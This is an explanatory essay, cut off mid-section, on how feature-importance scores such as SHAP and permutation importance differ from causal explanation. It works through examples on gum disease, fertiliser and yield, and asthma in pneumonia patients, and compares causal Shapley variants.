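# Why explainability is more than interpretability when machine-learning models are used for scientific insight

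## What do interpretability and explainability mean, and why do scientists need both words?

In machine learning, a computer fits a mathematical model to recorded examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. Scientists use such models to predict the shape of a protein, tomorrow's weather or a patient's risk of disease. Many also study the fitted model itself, hoping to learn something about nature from it. When discussing how far that works, researchers often treat "interpretability" and "explainability" as synonyms, but the two words can separate knowing what a model's predictions depend on (interpretability) from knowing how the world would respond to a change (explainability).

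An epidemiologist studying gum disease might train a model on health records and household surveys from several thousand adults. The model accurately identifies who has gum disease, even among people whose records weren't used in training. A standard tool then ranks the inputs by importance, and yellow fingertips and the number of bookshelves in the home come near the top. If a health department asked her what to do, she couldn't tell from the ranking whether scrubbing the stains off people's fingers or giving away bookshelves would help. She could answer both questions with common sense, but not if the inputs were the activity levels of four hundred genes.

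The fingertips and bookshelves are teaching examples from Bashir, Kebschull and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Inference in Clinical Research*, but the epidemiologist's procedure is common. Researchers train a model, score its inputs with a tool such as SHAP, and read the scores as insight into the natural process behind the data. *Rule of Thumb* (2026) lists work that does this in physics, chemistry, epidemiology, ecology, geology and policy-making.

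Here, *interpretability* means being able to say which features drive a model's predictions, and how. *Explainability* means being able to say how a change in one variable spreads to other variables and to the target in the phenomenon, the real-world process that produced the data. By these definitions, the epidemiologist has interpretability but not explainability. Many careful authors use the words differently, and some swap the two meanings.

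### What a trained model gives a scientist

The models discussed here are trained by supervised learning, in which every training example comes with the right answer. A spam filter, for instance, learns from emails that people have already marked as spam. A *feature* is an input variable the model uses to make its prediction, such as the number of bookshelves in someone's home. The *target* is the variable the model learns to predict, such as whether that person has gum disease.

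*Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics* (Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler, 2026) defines a model as a fixed function $f_\theta(x)$ that takes a measurement $x$ and returns a prediction. Training sets the parameters $\theta$. By this definition, Newton's law of gravity is also a model, though it has only one parameter, while a neural network may have millions.

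Developers usually judge a model by training it on part of the data and measuring its accuracy on the rest. A good score means that the model works on new people from the same population, living as they live now. In *Learning from learning machines*, Pion-Tonachini, Bouchard and colleagues (2021) call this generalisation and distinguish it from extrapolation, which is good performance on fundamentally different data. Predicting outcomes in a town where the health department has just delivered a bookshelf to every home would require extrapolation. No row of the epidemiologist's table comes from such a town, so her test score doesn't guarantee that the model will work there.

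### Correlation, cause and intervention

Two variables correlate when the value of one helps predict the value of the other, as when people with more bookshelves have less gum disease. Bashir and colleagues imagine that researchers find this correlation repeatedly over several years in large, representative samples. Bookshelves would still not protect anyone's gums, however large the sample. They define a cause as something that changes an outcome when perturbed. They admit that this definition is pragmatic, because it leaves open whether or how anyone could change, for example, a person's social position.

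Social position links book ownership to gum health. It is a *confounder*, a common cause that makes two variables vary together without either causing the other. Richer and better-educated people own more books and also see a dentist more often. A *mediator* is a variable through which one variable affects another. Knowledge of oral hygiene is a mediator if higher social position leads to more of it and that knowledge then keeps gums healthy.

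A *causal graph* is a diagram whose arrows show which variables directly influence which. In the gum disease example, arrows run from social position to bookshelves, from social position to knowledge, and from knowledge to gum disease. Leaving out an arrow is also a claim, in this case that bookshelves do not affect gums. The graph records assumptions that people can dispute. Bashir and colleagues note that gum disease may make teeth harder to clean, which would require an arrow from gum disease to tooth cleaning, the reverse of the usual direction.

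A *structural causal model* adds an equation for each variable in terms of its direct causes and noise. Karimi (2026), in *Position*, gives the formal version: a set of background variables with a probability distribution, a set of modelled variables, and a function that produces each modelled variable from its parents in the graph. A toy version for gum disease, with invented numbers, is

$$S = U_S, \qquad B = 2S + U_B, \qquad K = S + U_K, \qquad G = -K + U_G.$$

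$S$ is social position, $B$ bookshelves, $K$ knowledge of oral hygiene and $G$ the severity of gum disease, each on a scale whose average is zero. The $U$ terms are independent, normally distributed noise with variance 1. The right-hand side of each equation produces the left-hand side, whereas an ordinary equation has no direction.

An *intervention*, written $do(X = x)$, sets a variable $X$ to a value $x$ from outside the system. For example, holding a thermometer in hot tea raises its reading without warming the room. *MLSS 2019*, a set of lecture slides (Mooij, 2019), describes the ideal intervention as an externally enforced change that gives $X$ the chosen value and leaves the rest of the system untouched. The intervention deletes every arrow that points into $X$ in the graph and replaces the equation for $X$ with $X = x$.

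In the toy model, observing a variable and intervening on it can give very different results. Among people who own $b$ bookshelves (counted from the average), the average severity of gum disease is $-0.4b$, because the covariance of $B$ and $G$ is $-2$ and the variance of $B$ is 5. Owning more shelves therefore predicts healthier gums. But if we set $B = b$ by delivering bookshelves, we remove the equation for $B$. No other equation contains $B$, so average severity stays at zero whatever $b$ is. If we instead set social position to $s$, average knowledge moves to $s$ and average severity to $-s$. The *total effect* is the change in the target along all paths together, here $-1$ for each unit of social position.

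A good predictive model trained on data from this world will use bookshelves if they are its only feature. If it also has social position and knowledge, the best possible prediction is $-K$, which gives social position no weight. A reader of the importance ranking could easily conclude that social position does not matter, yet raising it by one unit would reduce gum disease exactly as much as raising knowledge by one unit.

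Flaxman, Carr and colleagues (2026), in *FADO*, found this pattern in simulated data. They built five small structural causal models and compared the SHAP score of selected features with the effect of changing them. They measured that effect as the target's average when an intervention sets the feature one standard deviation above its mean, minus the target's average when an intervention sets the feature one standard deviation below. A cause whose whole effect ran through a mediator got a low score despite its large effect. A variable caused by the target got a high score, although changing it would not change the target. Tooth loss, for example, is a good sign of gum disease, but replacing the teeth does not cure the disease.

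Asking what a model would predict if its inputs changed is another kind of "what if", and it is easy to mistake for an intervention on the phenomenon. If the epidemiologist enters a larger number of bookshelves into her trained model and runs it again, the predicted risk may well fall, but she has intervened only on the model. Karimi treats the model and the world as separate causal systems, each with its own structural causal model. A flawless experiment on the model can therefore leave the world unexamined. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), most feature attribution methods do not go beyond association in any case, and reading them causally requires assumptions about the origin of the data that researchers rarely state.

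### Rival vocabularies

Researchers have never settled on what the two words mean. Karimi traces the trouble over definitions back to the 1980s and notes that the field, called explainable AI or XAI, now has surveys of its surveys. In *Interpretable Machine Learning in Physics*, Wetzel, Ha and colleagues (2025) cite Zachary Lipton's essay *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, which called interpretability "both important and slippery". Some authors have dropped the distinction. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) distinguishes the two words but then says it will use them interchangeably, as most of the literature does.

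Others do distinguish the two terms, but differently. Leblanc (2023), in *On the Relationship Between Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning*, calls a predictor interpretable when a person can understand its decisions from the predictor alone. Leblanc uses explainability for methods that present hidden information about a predictor's decisions. This usage is common among computer scientists, and both terms concern the model. By contrast, *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations* (2026) already includes a meaningful connection to real-world concepts in its definition of interpretability.

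Three works about science come closer to the distinction needed here: *Explainable Machine Learning for Scientific Insights and Discoveries* (Roscher, Bohn and colleagues, 2019) and the papers by Pion-Tonachini and colleagues and by Gambhir and colleagues.

| Usage | Knowing the model | Knowing something beyond the model |
|---|---|---|
| Stipulated here | Interpretability: which features drive the predictions, and how | Explainability: how a change spreads through the phenomenon |
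| Roscher and colleagues | Interpretability: properties of the model in terms a human understands | Explainability: an interpretation joined to domain knowledge and a goal |
| Pion-Tonachini and colleagues | Explainability: how the model's internal mechanics work | Interpretability: properties of the world, such as cause and effect, seen through the model |
| Gambhir and colleagues | Interpretability: the model's structure | Explainability: the model's scientific content, matched to domain knowledge |
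| Leblanc | Both words | No word |

All three groups of scientists agree that understanding a model is not enough to understand its subject. Roscher and colleagues write that explainability usually cannot come from an algorithm alone. Pion-Tonachini and colleagues say that much of what is called explainable AI can describe the world only incidentally, because its methods are designed to find the parts of the data that made the predictions accurate. Gambhir and colleagues hold that explainability has no meaning without outside knowledge to compare the model with.

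Roscher and colleagues argue against an earlier definition by Montavon and colleagues, on which an explanation is the collection of features that contributed to a decision. They say such a collection explains something only in light of domain knowledge and what the scientist wants to find out. For example, "Why this decision?" needs a different answer from "Why this decision for patient A and not for the very similar patient B?" But explainability in their sense need not involve causes. Suppose the epidemiologist recognises yellow fingertips as a mark of smoking and so sees why they predict gum disease. She has plausibly explained the model's output in their sense, but to explain it in the stipulated sense she would also have to establish what would happen if people stopped smoking.

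Pion-Tonachini and colleagues draw a distinction close in substance to the one used here, and closer than any other. They contrast models that fitted the planets' motions with epicycles, which are circles riding on circles, with Newton's mechanics. The epicycles predicted well until new data arrived, whereas Newton's principles held far beyond the observations that had suggested them. The larger difference from this report is that they swap the two words. What they call interpretability is this report's explainability, though somewhat broader, since it includes any property of the world that a scientist can discover through the model. Their conclusion that explainability is insufficient for science therefore means, in the terms used here, that interpretability is insufficient. They fairly note that the concepts matter more than the terms, but a sentence quoted out of context can seem to support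 the opposite of what they meant.

Gambhir and colleagues separate form from content. Newton's law of gravity is equally interpretable whether the gravitational constant has its measured value or the value 1, because the form of the law is the same. In cosmology, researchers use simple empirical formulas to describe the density of dark matter halos, the clumps of unseen matter in which galaxies sit. These formulas are interpretable but not explainable, because researchers know what each parameter does to the curve but cannot explain why the curve has that shape. The domain knowledge that would fill such a gap may be causal or may be a symmetry principle, which is not a claim about what changes what. Gambhir and colleagues' definition of explainability is therefore broader on this point than the stipulated one.

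They also hold that explainable but uninterpretable models do not, in general, exist, because a scientist first identifies some component or behaviour of the model and then relates it to what the field knows. This follows from their definitions but not from the stipulated ones, under which explainability depends on what someone knows about the phenomenon, and that knowledge need not come from a predictive model. For example, a randomised trial of a stop-smoking programme that measures both inflammation and gum disease can show how quitting changes each of them, with no model to interpret. Flaxman and colleagues offer an example from machine learning. Their neural network takes a table of data and estimates how intervening on each feature would affect the target, and the user need not know how the network produces its estimates. The estimates are only part of an explanation, though, because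 they give the size of each effect but not how it comes about.

### Different questions, different evidence

The strongest reason for keeping both words is that no gain in predictive accuracy turns interpretability into explainability. Wetzel and colleagues imagine an oracle whose predictions are perfect, and point out that scientists would still want to ask it why and how. They list interpreting an algorithm and gaining scientific understanding separately, and say that the first does not necessarily lead to the second. Posner, Lei and Schölkopf (2026) say more bluntly in *From Observation to Insight* that interpretability research interprets the model rather than the world.

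Karimi goes further and argues that every question people bring to explainable AI is ultimately causal, so the true causal model is the missing standard for judging whether an answer is correct. Karimi's theorem states that this model is enough to answer all of these questions, but much of that conclusion is already contained in the paper's definitions, which count an answer as accurate and complete only when it matches what the true causal model predicts. Philosophers of science disagree about whether every good explanation has to be causal.

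The two achievements also call for different evidence. The epidemiologist can check a claim about what drives a model's predictions by changing inputs, removing features or retraining the model. To support a claim about what drives gum disease, she needs either an experiment or assumptions about the causal graph, and Bashir and colleagues stress that nobody can prove those assumptions from the data alone. Flaxman and colleagues point out that when all the relationships are linear and all the noise is normally distributed, as in the toy model above, scientists generally cannot tell from observations which of two correlated variables is the cause. Two scientists can therefore agree on the data, the trained model and its ranking of features, and still disagree about what would happen if somebody changed one of those features.

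## What does a list of important features leave out?

An importance score comes from a fixed calculation. The easiest way to see what conclusions it can support is to do the calculation by hand for an invented system whose causes are known. Permutation importance and the Shapley value are enough for this purpose, and Flaxman and colleagues name them as the widely adopted scores.

### Shuffling columns and sharing credit

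Permutation importance measures how much accuracy a model loses when someone shuffles the values of one feature. The epidemiologist with the gum-disease data would first record her trained model's error. Next, she would shuffle the bookshelf column, so that each person gets somebody else's number of bookshelves, and leave the other columns alone. She would run the same model on the shuffled table without retraining it. The increase in error is the importance of bookshelves. She would then restore the column and move on to the next feature. If the model's formula doesn't contain a feature, shuffling it changes no predictions, so its importance is exactly zero.

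Shapley values start from a single prediction. Lloyd Shapley devised them in 1953 to divide the winnings of a cooperative game among its players. In machine learning the players are the features, and the winnings are the gap between the prediction for one case and the average prediction. Suppose the model puts one man's risk of gum disease at 30 per cent when the average is 20. To share out the ten points, begin as if none of his feature values were available, so that the best answer is the average. Then reveal his values one at a time, and credit each feature with the change in the expected prediction when its value arrives. The credit depends on the order, because a feature that arrives after a similar one has little left to add. The Shapley value therefore averages over all possible orders:

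$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr].$$

Here $N$ is the set of all $n$ features, $S$ is a set of features already revealed, and $v(S)$ is the expected prediction given the values of the features in $S$. The term in square brackets is the change in the expected prediction when feature $i$ is added to $S$. The fraction is the probability that exactly the members of $S$ come before $i$ in a random ordering of the features. With three features, this probability is 1/3 when $i$ comes first, 1/6 for each single feature that might precede it, and 1/3 when $i$ comes last.

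The shares always add up to the gap. As *Local Additive Feature Attribution* recounts, Shapley proved that only his rule does this while also treating interchangeable players equally, giving nothing to a player who adds nothing, and making a player's share of a combined game the sum of their shares in the separate games. An exact calculation needs $v(S)$ for all $2^n$ sets of features, which is generally infeasible beyond about twenty features. SHAP, which Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee published in 2017, is a family of faster methods. To rank features for a whole dataset, analysts average each feature's absolute Shapley value over all cases.

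Shapley's proof leaves $v(S)$ open, so someone has to decide what the model should use in place of the features not yet revealed. A common choice is to draw them at random from the whole dataset, regardless of the revealed values, which gives *marginal* Shapley values. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) gives the formula for a linear model. Feature $j$'s share is $\alpha_j(x_j - E[X_j])$, its coefficient $\alpha_j$ times the difference between its value and its average.

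### From fertiliser to grain

Now take a farm with many fields. $X_1$ is the fertiliser spread on a field, $X_2$ the nitrogen in the leaves, $Y$ the yield and $D$ the grain that the farm delivers to its buyer. The target is $Y$. The numbers are invented, and each variable counts from its own average:

$$X_1 = U_1, \qquad X_2 = 2X_1 + U_2, \qquad Y = 3X_2 + U_Y, \qquad D = Y + U_D.$$

The $U$ terms are independent, normally distributed noise with variance 1. Fertiliser acts on yield only through leaf nitrogen, which is therefore a mediator. Delivered grain is a consequence of yield, with noise from spillage and weighing errors.

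The effects of interventions follow from the equations. One more unit of fertiliser raises leaf nitrogen by 2 and so raises yield by $2 \times 3 = 6$. Setting leaf nitrogen one unit higher, perhaps with a spray, raises yield by 3. Taking a sack of grain off the lorry changes $D$ but not the yield, because $D$ does not appear in the equation for $Y$.

What would a well-trained model make of these data? Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, restate the standard theorem that the prediction with the lowest mean squared error is the conditional expectation of the target given the features. In this case, it takes two lines to find. Leaf nitrogen gives one estimate of yield, $3X_2$, which is off by $U_Y$. Delivered grain gives another, $D$ itself, which is off by $U_D$. The two errors are independent and equally large, so the best prediction is the average of the two estimates:

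$$f = 1.5\,X_2 + 0.5\,D.$$

The model gives fertiliser no weight because fertiliser adds no information about yield once leaf nitrogen is included. The prediction error is $(U_Y - U_D)/2$, which has variance 0.5. Yield has variance 46, so the model accounts for about 99 per cent of its variation.

Calculating the scores requires only the variances. Leaf nitrogen has variance $2^2 \times 1 + 1 = 5$, yield has $3^2 \times 5 + 1 = 46$, and delivered grain has 47. By the linear rule, the Shapley values for a field are $0$ for fertiliser, $1.5x_2$ for leaf nitrogen and $0.5d$ for delivered grain. The average absolute value of a normal variable with mean zero is $\sqrt{2/\pi} \approx 0.798$ times its standard deviation. The scores are therefore $1.5 \times \sqrt{5} \times 0.798 \approx 2.68$ for leaf nitrogen and $0.5 \times \sqrt{47} \times 0.798 \approx 2.74$ for delivered grain.

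Permutation importance gives the same order. Shuffling a feature replaces each field's value with an independent one, and the difference between the two values has twice the feature's variance. The mean squared error therefore rises by $2\alpha_j^2$ times that variance, which is $2 \times 0.25 \times 47 = 23.5$ for delivered grain and $2 \times 2.25 \times 5 = 22.5$ for leaf nitrogen.

| Feature | Weight in the model | Mean absolute Shapley value | Permutation importance | Rise in yield if someone raises the feature by one unit |
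|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delivered grain, $D$ | 0.5 | 2.74 | 23.5 | 0 |
| Leaf nitrogen, $X_2$ | 1.5 | 2.68 | 22.5 | 3 |
| Fertiliser, $X_1$ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6 |

The last column ranks the features in the opposite order to the scores, partly because of the units. An increase of one standard deviation raises yield by 6.7 for leaf nitrogen and by 6 for fertiliser, so measuring in standard deviations would swap those two. Delivered grain stays at zero in any units.

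Every score in the table is correct about the model. Its predictions would collapse without the delivery records or the leaf measurements, but losing the fertiliser records would not change them. The scores fully answer the interpretability question. For a farmer who wants a bigger harvest, however, the top feature, delivered grain, is no help, and fertiliser, the thing she can most easily change, is at the bottom with a score of exactly zero. The list also leaves out the route from fertiliser through nitrogen to yield, which explainability requires. Even the weight on leaf nitrogen is misleading as an effect, because the model splits its reliance between nitrogen and delivered grain, making the weight 1.5 when the true effect is 3.

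Grain delivered after the harvest shouldn't be used to predict it, and deleting that column helps a little. The best predictor becomes $3X_2$, whose weight equals the effect of leaf nitrogen, but fertiliser still scores zero. If an agronomist also deletes leaf nitrogen, the best predictor is $6X_1$ and fertiliser's score rises from 0 to 4.8, although its effect on yield was 6 all along. To choose the columns that make the weight match the total effect, she has to know that nitrogen lies between fertiliser and yield and that delivery comes after yield, so she needs the causal graph before she starts. Everybody knows that graph for a farm, but often nobody knows it for the activity levels of four hundred genes.

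### Asthma and pneumonia

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a similar case with real patients. In a large project in the mid-1990s, researchers tried to predict which people with pneumonia would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home. One of the methods they tested produced readable rules, including one that patients with a history of asthma had a *lower* risk of dying.

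The pattern was in the data. Asthmatics who arrived with pneumonia usually went straight to intensive care, where treatment was so effective that they died at a lower rate than pneumonia patients overall. In a later talk, Caruana (2017) added that people with asthma also tend to seek help sooner.

Asthma thus affected survival in two ways. It made pneumonia more dangerous, but it also led to intensive care, whose benefit outweighed the added danger. None of the 46 features recorded treatment after admission, so the model could only attribute the benefit of this missing mediator to asthma. In the farm example, by contrast, the table included the mediator, and the model attributed the whole effect to it and none to the cause behind it.

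The rule correctly predicted low risk for asthmatics who would receive the usual care. Using it as planned would have made it false, because a hospital that sent asthmatics home because of their low predicted risk would have withdrawn the care that made the risk low.

The project's most accurate models were neural networks, but the researchers decided not to use them on patients. They assumed that the networks had also learned the asthma pattern, and they could not tell what similar patterns the networks might contain. Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the datasets, with 14,199 patients, and trained a model that adds up one curve for each feature plus a few terms for pairs of features. Anyone can inspect each curve. The model was slightly more accurate than the alternatives they tried, and it too had learned the asthma pattern. Chronic lung disease and a history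 of chest pain also appeared to protect patients, and Caruana and colleagues suspect that this, too, was because these patients received earlier and more aggressive care.

Few models are more interpretable than this one, and that was useful because people can remove an error they can see. But the asthma curve looks the same whether asthma protects people or just gets them into intensive care. People needed to know how hospitals treat asthmatics to tell which was true. Caruana and colleagues warn against reading the curves causally. They note that some curves would change if someone added or removed other features and retrained the model, as fertiliser's score did on the farm.

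### Switching to another Shapley variant

Attribution methods often disagree. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* cites a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. One might therefore hope that fertiliser received an attribution of zero because of a poor choice of method.

Shapley methods differ most importantly in how they fill in the features not yet revealed. The marginal variant draws them from the whole dataset, while the conditional variant draws them only from cases that match the revealed values. Under the conditional variant, revealing heavy fertiliser use therefore also raises the expected leaf nitrogen. The two variants agree only when the features are independent, and fertiliser use and leaf nitrogen are strongly dependent.

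In the farm example, the conditional variant gives fertiliser some credit instead of none. When fertiliser comes first in the order, which has weight 1/3, it moves the expected prediction from 0 to $6x_1$. It adds nothing when it comes after leaf nitrogen, and very little when only delivered grain precedes it. Its Shapley value is about $2.1x_1 - 0.01d$. The mean absolute values are 1.6 for fertiliser, 2.07 for leaf nitrogen and 2.10 for delivered grain, so the list still ranks delivered grain, the useless variable, first.

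The conditional variant also loses the one thing the marginal scores had right, because it gives a substantial score to fertiliser, which the model does not use. Janzing and colleagues object to the variant for this reason. In their example, two features are always both 0 or both 1, and the model returns the first. The second feature still gets a conditional Shapley value of plus or minus 1/4, although changing it could not alter the output. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with conditional expectations and used marginal ones as a convenient approximation, but Janzing and colleagues argue that SHAP should be defined with the marginal ones.

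They tested the two variants on linear models, with simulated data and with measurements from smartphones, and the marginal values came much closer to the correct answer. That result carries little weight, since they took the correct answer to be $\alpha_j(x_j - E[X_j])$, which is the marginal Shapley value of a linear model. Their conceptual argument is stronger, and it uses the language of interventions. They distinguish the real feature of an object from the number that someone feeds into the algorithm. Overwriting the fertiliser cell in a spreadsheet leaves the nitrogen cell as it was. If $T$ is the set of inputs that someone overwrites and $\bar{T}$ is the rest, then

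$$E[\text{output} \mid do(X_T = x_T)] = E[f(x_T, X_{\bar{T}})],$$

and the right-hand side is exactly the marginal choice of $v(T)$. For this reason, researchers also call the marginal variant "interventional".

The equation is correct, but the intervention it describes is a change to a value in the spreadsheet. Janzing and colleagues explain in a footnote that $Y$ stands for the number the algorithm returns, not for anything outside the computer. Flaxman and colleagues spell out the flat causal graph that the equation presupposes, with an arrow from every input to the output and no arrows between inputs. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) likewise treats the marginal variant as a special case in which the inputs do not act on each other. In a real field they do. For example, spreading more fertiliser changes the nitrogen in the leaves, but the flat graph omits the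 arrow between them. Someone who reads "interventional SHAP" in a software manual could easily mistake the effect of editing a cell in the spreadsheet for the effect of treating a field.

Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020) show in *Causal Shapley Values* that marginal Shapley values can represent only direct effects, so a root cause that acts through other features is left out of the explanation. They imagine a model that predicts bicycle rentals from temperature and ignores the season. Marginal Shapley values explain a 13-degree day the same way in winter as in autumn, although that temperature is unusually warm for winter and cool for autumn.

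Conditional values have a different defect, which Heskes and colleagues show with four possible causal structures for the same two features. The first feature causes the second, the second causes the first, they share a hidden cause, or each influences the other. The joint distribution of the features and the standard conditional Shapley values are the same in all four structures, even though changing the first feature changes the second in only some of them.

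The same trick works on the farm, and it rules out far more than one variant. Turn every arrow around, so that delivered grain causes yield, yield causes leaf nitrogen, and leaf nitrogen causes fertiliser use:

$$Y = \tfrac{46}{47}D + \text{noise}, \qquad X_2 = \tfrac{15}{46}Y + \text{noise}, \qquad X_1 = \tfrac{2}{5}X_2 + \text{noise}.$$

With suitable noise variances, the reversed farm generates exactly the same distribution of data as the original, so it has the same best predictor, the same permutation importances and the same Shapley values of both kinds. On the reversed farm, however, one more unit of delivered grain raises yield by 0.98, and fertiliser does nothing. Any score that depends only on the data and the model is the same on both farms, so it cannot show which one the farmer owns. People reject the reversed version at once because they already know, without the table, that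 grain has to grow before anyone can deliver it.

The problem can also arise without a chain of causes. Martin and Haufe describe a hypothetical patient who eats breakfast before a blood test for diabetes. The glucose reading depends on the carbohydrates in the breakfast and on whether the patient has diabetes, while breakfast and diabetes are independent of each other. The Shapley values show a large breakfast as lowering the probability of diabetes, because it accounts for a high reading and so leaves less reason to suspect the disease. The model is right to use breakfast in this way, and the marginal variant would give the same sign, but eating a large breakfast doesn't protect anyone from diabetes. In a second simulation, a high body-mass index was associated with more diabetes when considered alone, but its Shapley values pointed to less. Martin and Haufe conclude that Shapley values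 computed purely from data are unsuitable for scientific discovery. Their own remedy requires the causal graph, as do the other Shapley methods meant to explain the phenomenon.

In practice, switching between variants of SHAP may not change the list much. Flaxman and colleagues ran three common versions on simulated data from five families of causal models and found that they behaved very similarly. The researchers had deliberately included several misleading features, and among these, all three versions scored a noisy copy of the target highest. That feature corresponds to delivered grain.

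### Scores as hints

In *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, a position paper with nearly fifty authors, Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) argue that attributions based on association "can at best serve as hypothesis-generating hints". In one of their examples, a tool marks age as important in a loan decision. Age might affect whether people repay, it might stand in for some other variable, or the model might reflect past bias in lending. Age might even have no association with repayment and merely help the model correct another feature, as breakfast did with glucose. Afroogh and colleagues would accept a stronger claim only with evidence about the causal structure and about whether the relationship holds across different environments. Karimi and Haufe co-wrote the paper, so it is not entirely independent support, but the example of the two farms supports its conclusion regardless of who wrote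 it.

The hints from the list are not equally good. A farmer who tested the features in order of importance would waste her first experiment on delivered grain but learn something useful from her second, on leaf nitrogen. A false lead like delivered grain wastes one trial, but the fertiliser's zero importance is more dangerous. If she dropped every feature with zero importance before planning her experiments, which might seem sensible, she would never test the fertiliser.

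## How can a change be traced from one variable to the others?

The task is easiest when somebody has already drawn the correct causal graph. Take a person who starts to exercise and wants lower blood pressure. Exercise may act on the heart and blood vessels directly. It also burns fat, and a lighter body has lower blood pressure. But exercise makes people hungry, and if they eat more, some of the weight comes back. In an invented linear version, $E$ is exercise, $F$ is food eaten, $W$ is weight and $P$ is blood pressure, each counted from its average:

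$$E = U_E, \qquad F = E + U_F, \qquad W = -2E + F + U_W, \qquad P = -3E + W + U_P.$$

The number in front of each cause is the strength of its arrow, and the $U$ terms are independent noise.

### Effects along paths

One more unit of exercise raises food eaten by 1 and changes weight by $-2 + 1 = -1$. The total effect of exercise on blood pressure is $-3 - 1 = -4$. The rule used in *Causal SHAP* (Ng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives the same number directly from the graph by multiplying the strengths of the arrows along each path and adding up the products.

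$$\underbrace{-3}_{E \to P} \;+\; \underbrace{(-2)(1)}_{E \to W \to P} \;+\; \underbrace{(1)(1)(1)}_{E \to F \to W \to P} \;=\; -4$$

For a large graph, a computer can calculate the total effects between all pairs of variables at once. If a matrix $B$ holds the strength of the arrow from $k$ to $j$ in row $j$ and column $k$, then $(I-B)^{-1}$ contains every total effect. This matrix equals $I + B + B^2 + \dots$, where $B^2$ gives the effects along paths of two arrows, $B^3$ along paths of three, and so on up to the longest path.

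The *direct effect* of exercise is the change in blood pressure when someone changes exercise and holds food and weight fixed, here $-3$. The *indirect effect* is the part that passes through mediators, here $-1$, the sum of $-2$ through weight alone and $+1$ through appetite. The product rule fails in nonlinear systems because an arrow's strength can depend on the values of other variables. The direct effect then also depends on the values at which the mediators are held.

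Which effect matters depends on the decision. A doctor whose patients will eat as they please should expect $-4$. If the doctor also fixes their diet, the path through appetite is blocked and the effect is $-5$. Similarly, the pneumonia model that rated asthmatics as low-risk may have reflected the total effect of asthma, including the effect of intensive care. A hospital deciding whether to send asthmatics home needed the effect of asthma with treatment held at the level available at home.

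### Sharing credit with the graph in hand

An effect describes what a change would do on average, whereas an attribution divides a single prediction among the variables. *Feature Attribution in Directed Acyclic Graphs Using Edge Intervention* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference with an imaginary model of heart-attack risk. On average, each extra point of body-mass index adds 1 percentage point of risk and each lost hour of sleep adds 2. Someone whose body-mass index is five points above the baseline person's, and who sleeps two hours less, should have 9 percentage points more risk. The model predicts 11 more because the two problems make each other worse. The average effects do not determine how to split the 11 points, but an attribution could, for example, assign 6.5 to body-mass index and 4.5 to sleep.

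Causal Shapley values, the method of Heskes and colleagues, keep the Shapley formula and change only $v(S)$, the expected prediction when the features in $S$ have been revealed. They set the revealed features by intervention and let the others respond as the causal graph dictates:

$$v(S) = E[f(X) \mid do(X_S = x_S)].$$

Two cases from slides by Bucur (2025), a co-author of the method, show why the graph matters. In both, there are two features with average zero, and the model uses only the second, $f = \beta x_2$. The expected value of the second feature, given the first, is $\alpha x_1$. In the chain, $X_1$ causes $X_2$, while in the fork, $X_2$ causes $X_1$.

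In the chain, setting $X_1$ before $X_2$ moves the expected prediction to $\alpha\beta x_1$, while setting it after $X_2$ adds nothing. The causal Shapley value of $X_1$ is the average of these two contributions, $\tfrac12\alpha\beta x_1$. In the fork, setting $X_1$ does not change $X_2$, so the causal Shapley value of $X_1$ is zero. The marginal Shapley value of $X_1$ is zero in both cases, and the conditional one is $\tfrac12\alpha\beta x_1$ in both.

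The factor of one half means that a causal Shapley value is not a total effect, since the credit is split between $X_1$ and its mediator. Causal Shapley values also explain the output of the fitted model, so if the model relies on a consequence of the target, like the delivered grain in the farm example, that feature still receives credit even when the graph is correct. As Sun and colleagues point out, a related method, do-Shapley, replaces $f(X)$ with the target itself. A consequence of the target then receives no credit.

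Flaxman and colleagues compared the two methods on simulated data, giving both the true causal model. Across five families of simulations, the do-Shapley values correlated with the true total effects at 0.94 to 0.98, and the causal Shapley values at 0.52 to 0.77. When there are many features, both methods take as much computation as ordinary Shapley values, but the causal graph can reduce the work. If a mediator carries the whole effect of the variables before it, fixing those variables as well as the mediator changes nothing, so many sets of fixed variables must have the same value. Witter, Parafita and colleagues group such sets together in *Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values*.

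Sun and colleagues also object that interventions on whole features give a mediator credit for what it only passes on. In their example, $X_1$ is a random number between 0 and 1, $X_2$ is $X_1$ plus another such number, and the output is the larger of the two, which is always $X_2$. They explain the output when $X_1 = 1$ and $X_2 = 2$. When $X_2$ comes first in the order, it gets credit for the entire output of 2, including the part that came from $X_1$. Averaging over the two possible orders gives a credit of 0.75 to $X_1$ and 1.25 to $X_2$.

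Their own method, DAG-SHAP, assigns credit to arrows. An intervention on an arrow fixes the value that one variable passes to another and leaves the other arrows alone. The intervention on the arrow into $X_2$ must come before the one on the arrow out of it, so $X_2$ gets credit only for what it adds to the effect of $X_1$. Setting $X_1$ to 1 gives an expected output of 1.5, and $X_2$ adds the remaining 0.5. Summing over each feature's outgoing arrows gives 1.5 to $X_1$ and 0.5 to $X_2$.

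Those figures use an output of zero as the baseline, but the general definition of DAG-SHAP uses the average output, which is 1 in this example. With that baseline, the arrow method gives each feature 0.5, while interventions on whole features give $X_1$ 0.25 and $X_2$ 0.75. So $X_1$ does not deserve more credit than $X_2$, contrary to what Sun and colleagues say, but DAG-SHAP still gives $X_1$ the 0.25 of credit that interventions on whole features wrongly assign to $X_2$.

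### A test on gene regulation

Biologists often have thousands of features, far too many to compute exact Shapley values. They also often know part of the causal graph. For instance, curated databases list the genes regulated by each transcription factor, a protein that switches other genes on or off. A model trained on gene activity may rely mostly on the regulated genes, in which case ordinary attributions miss the factor that regulates them.

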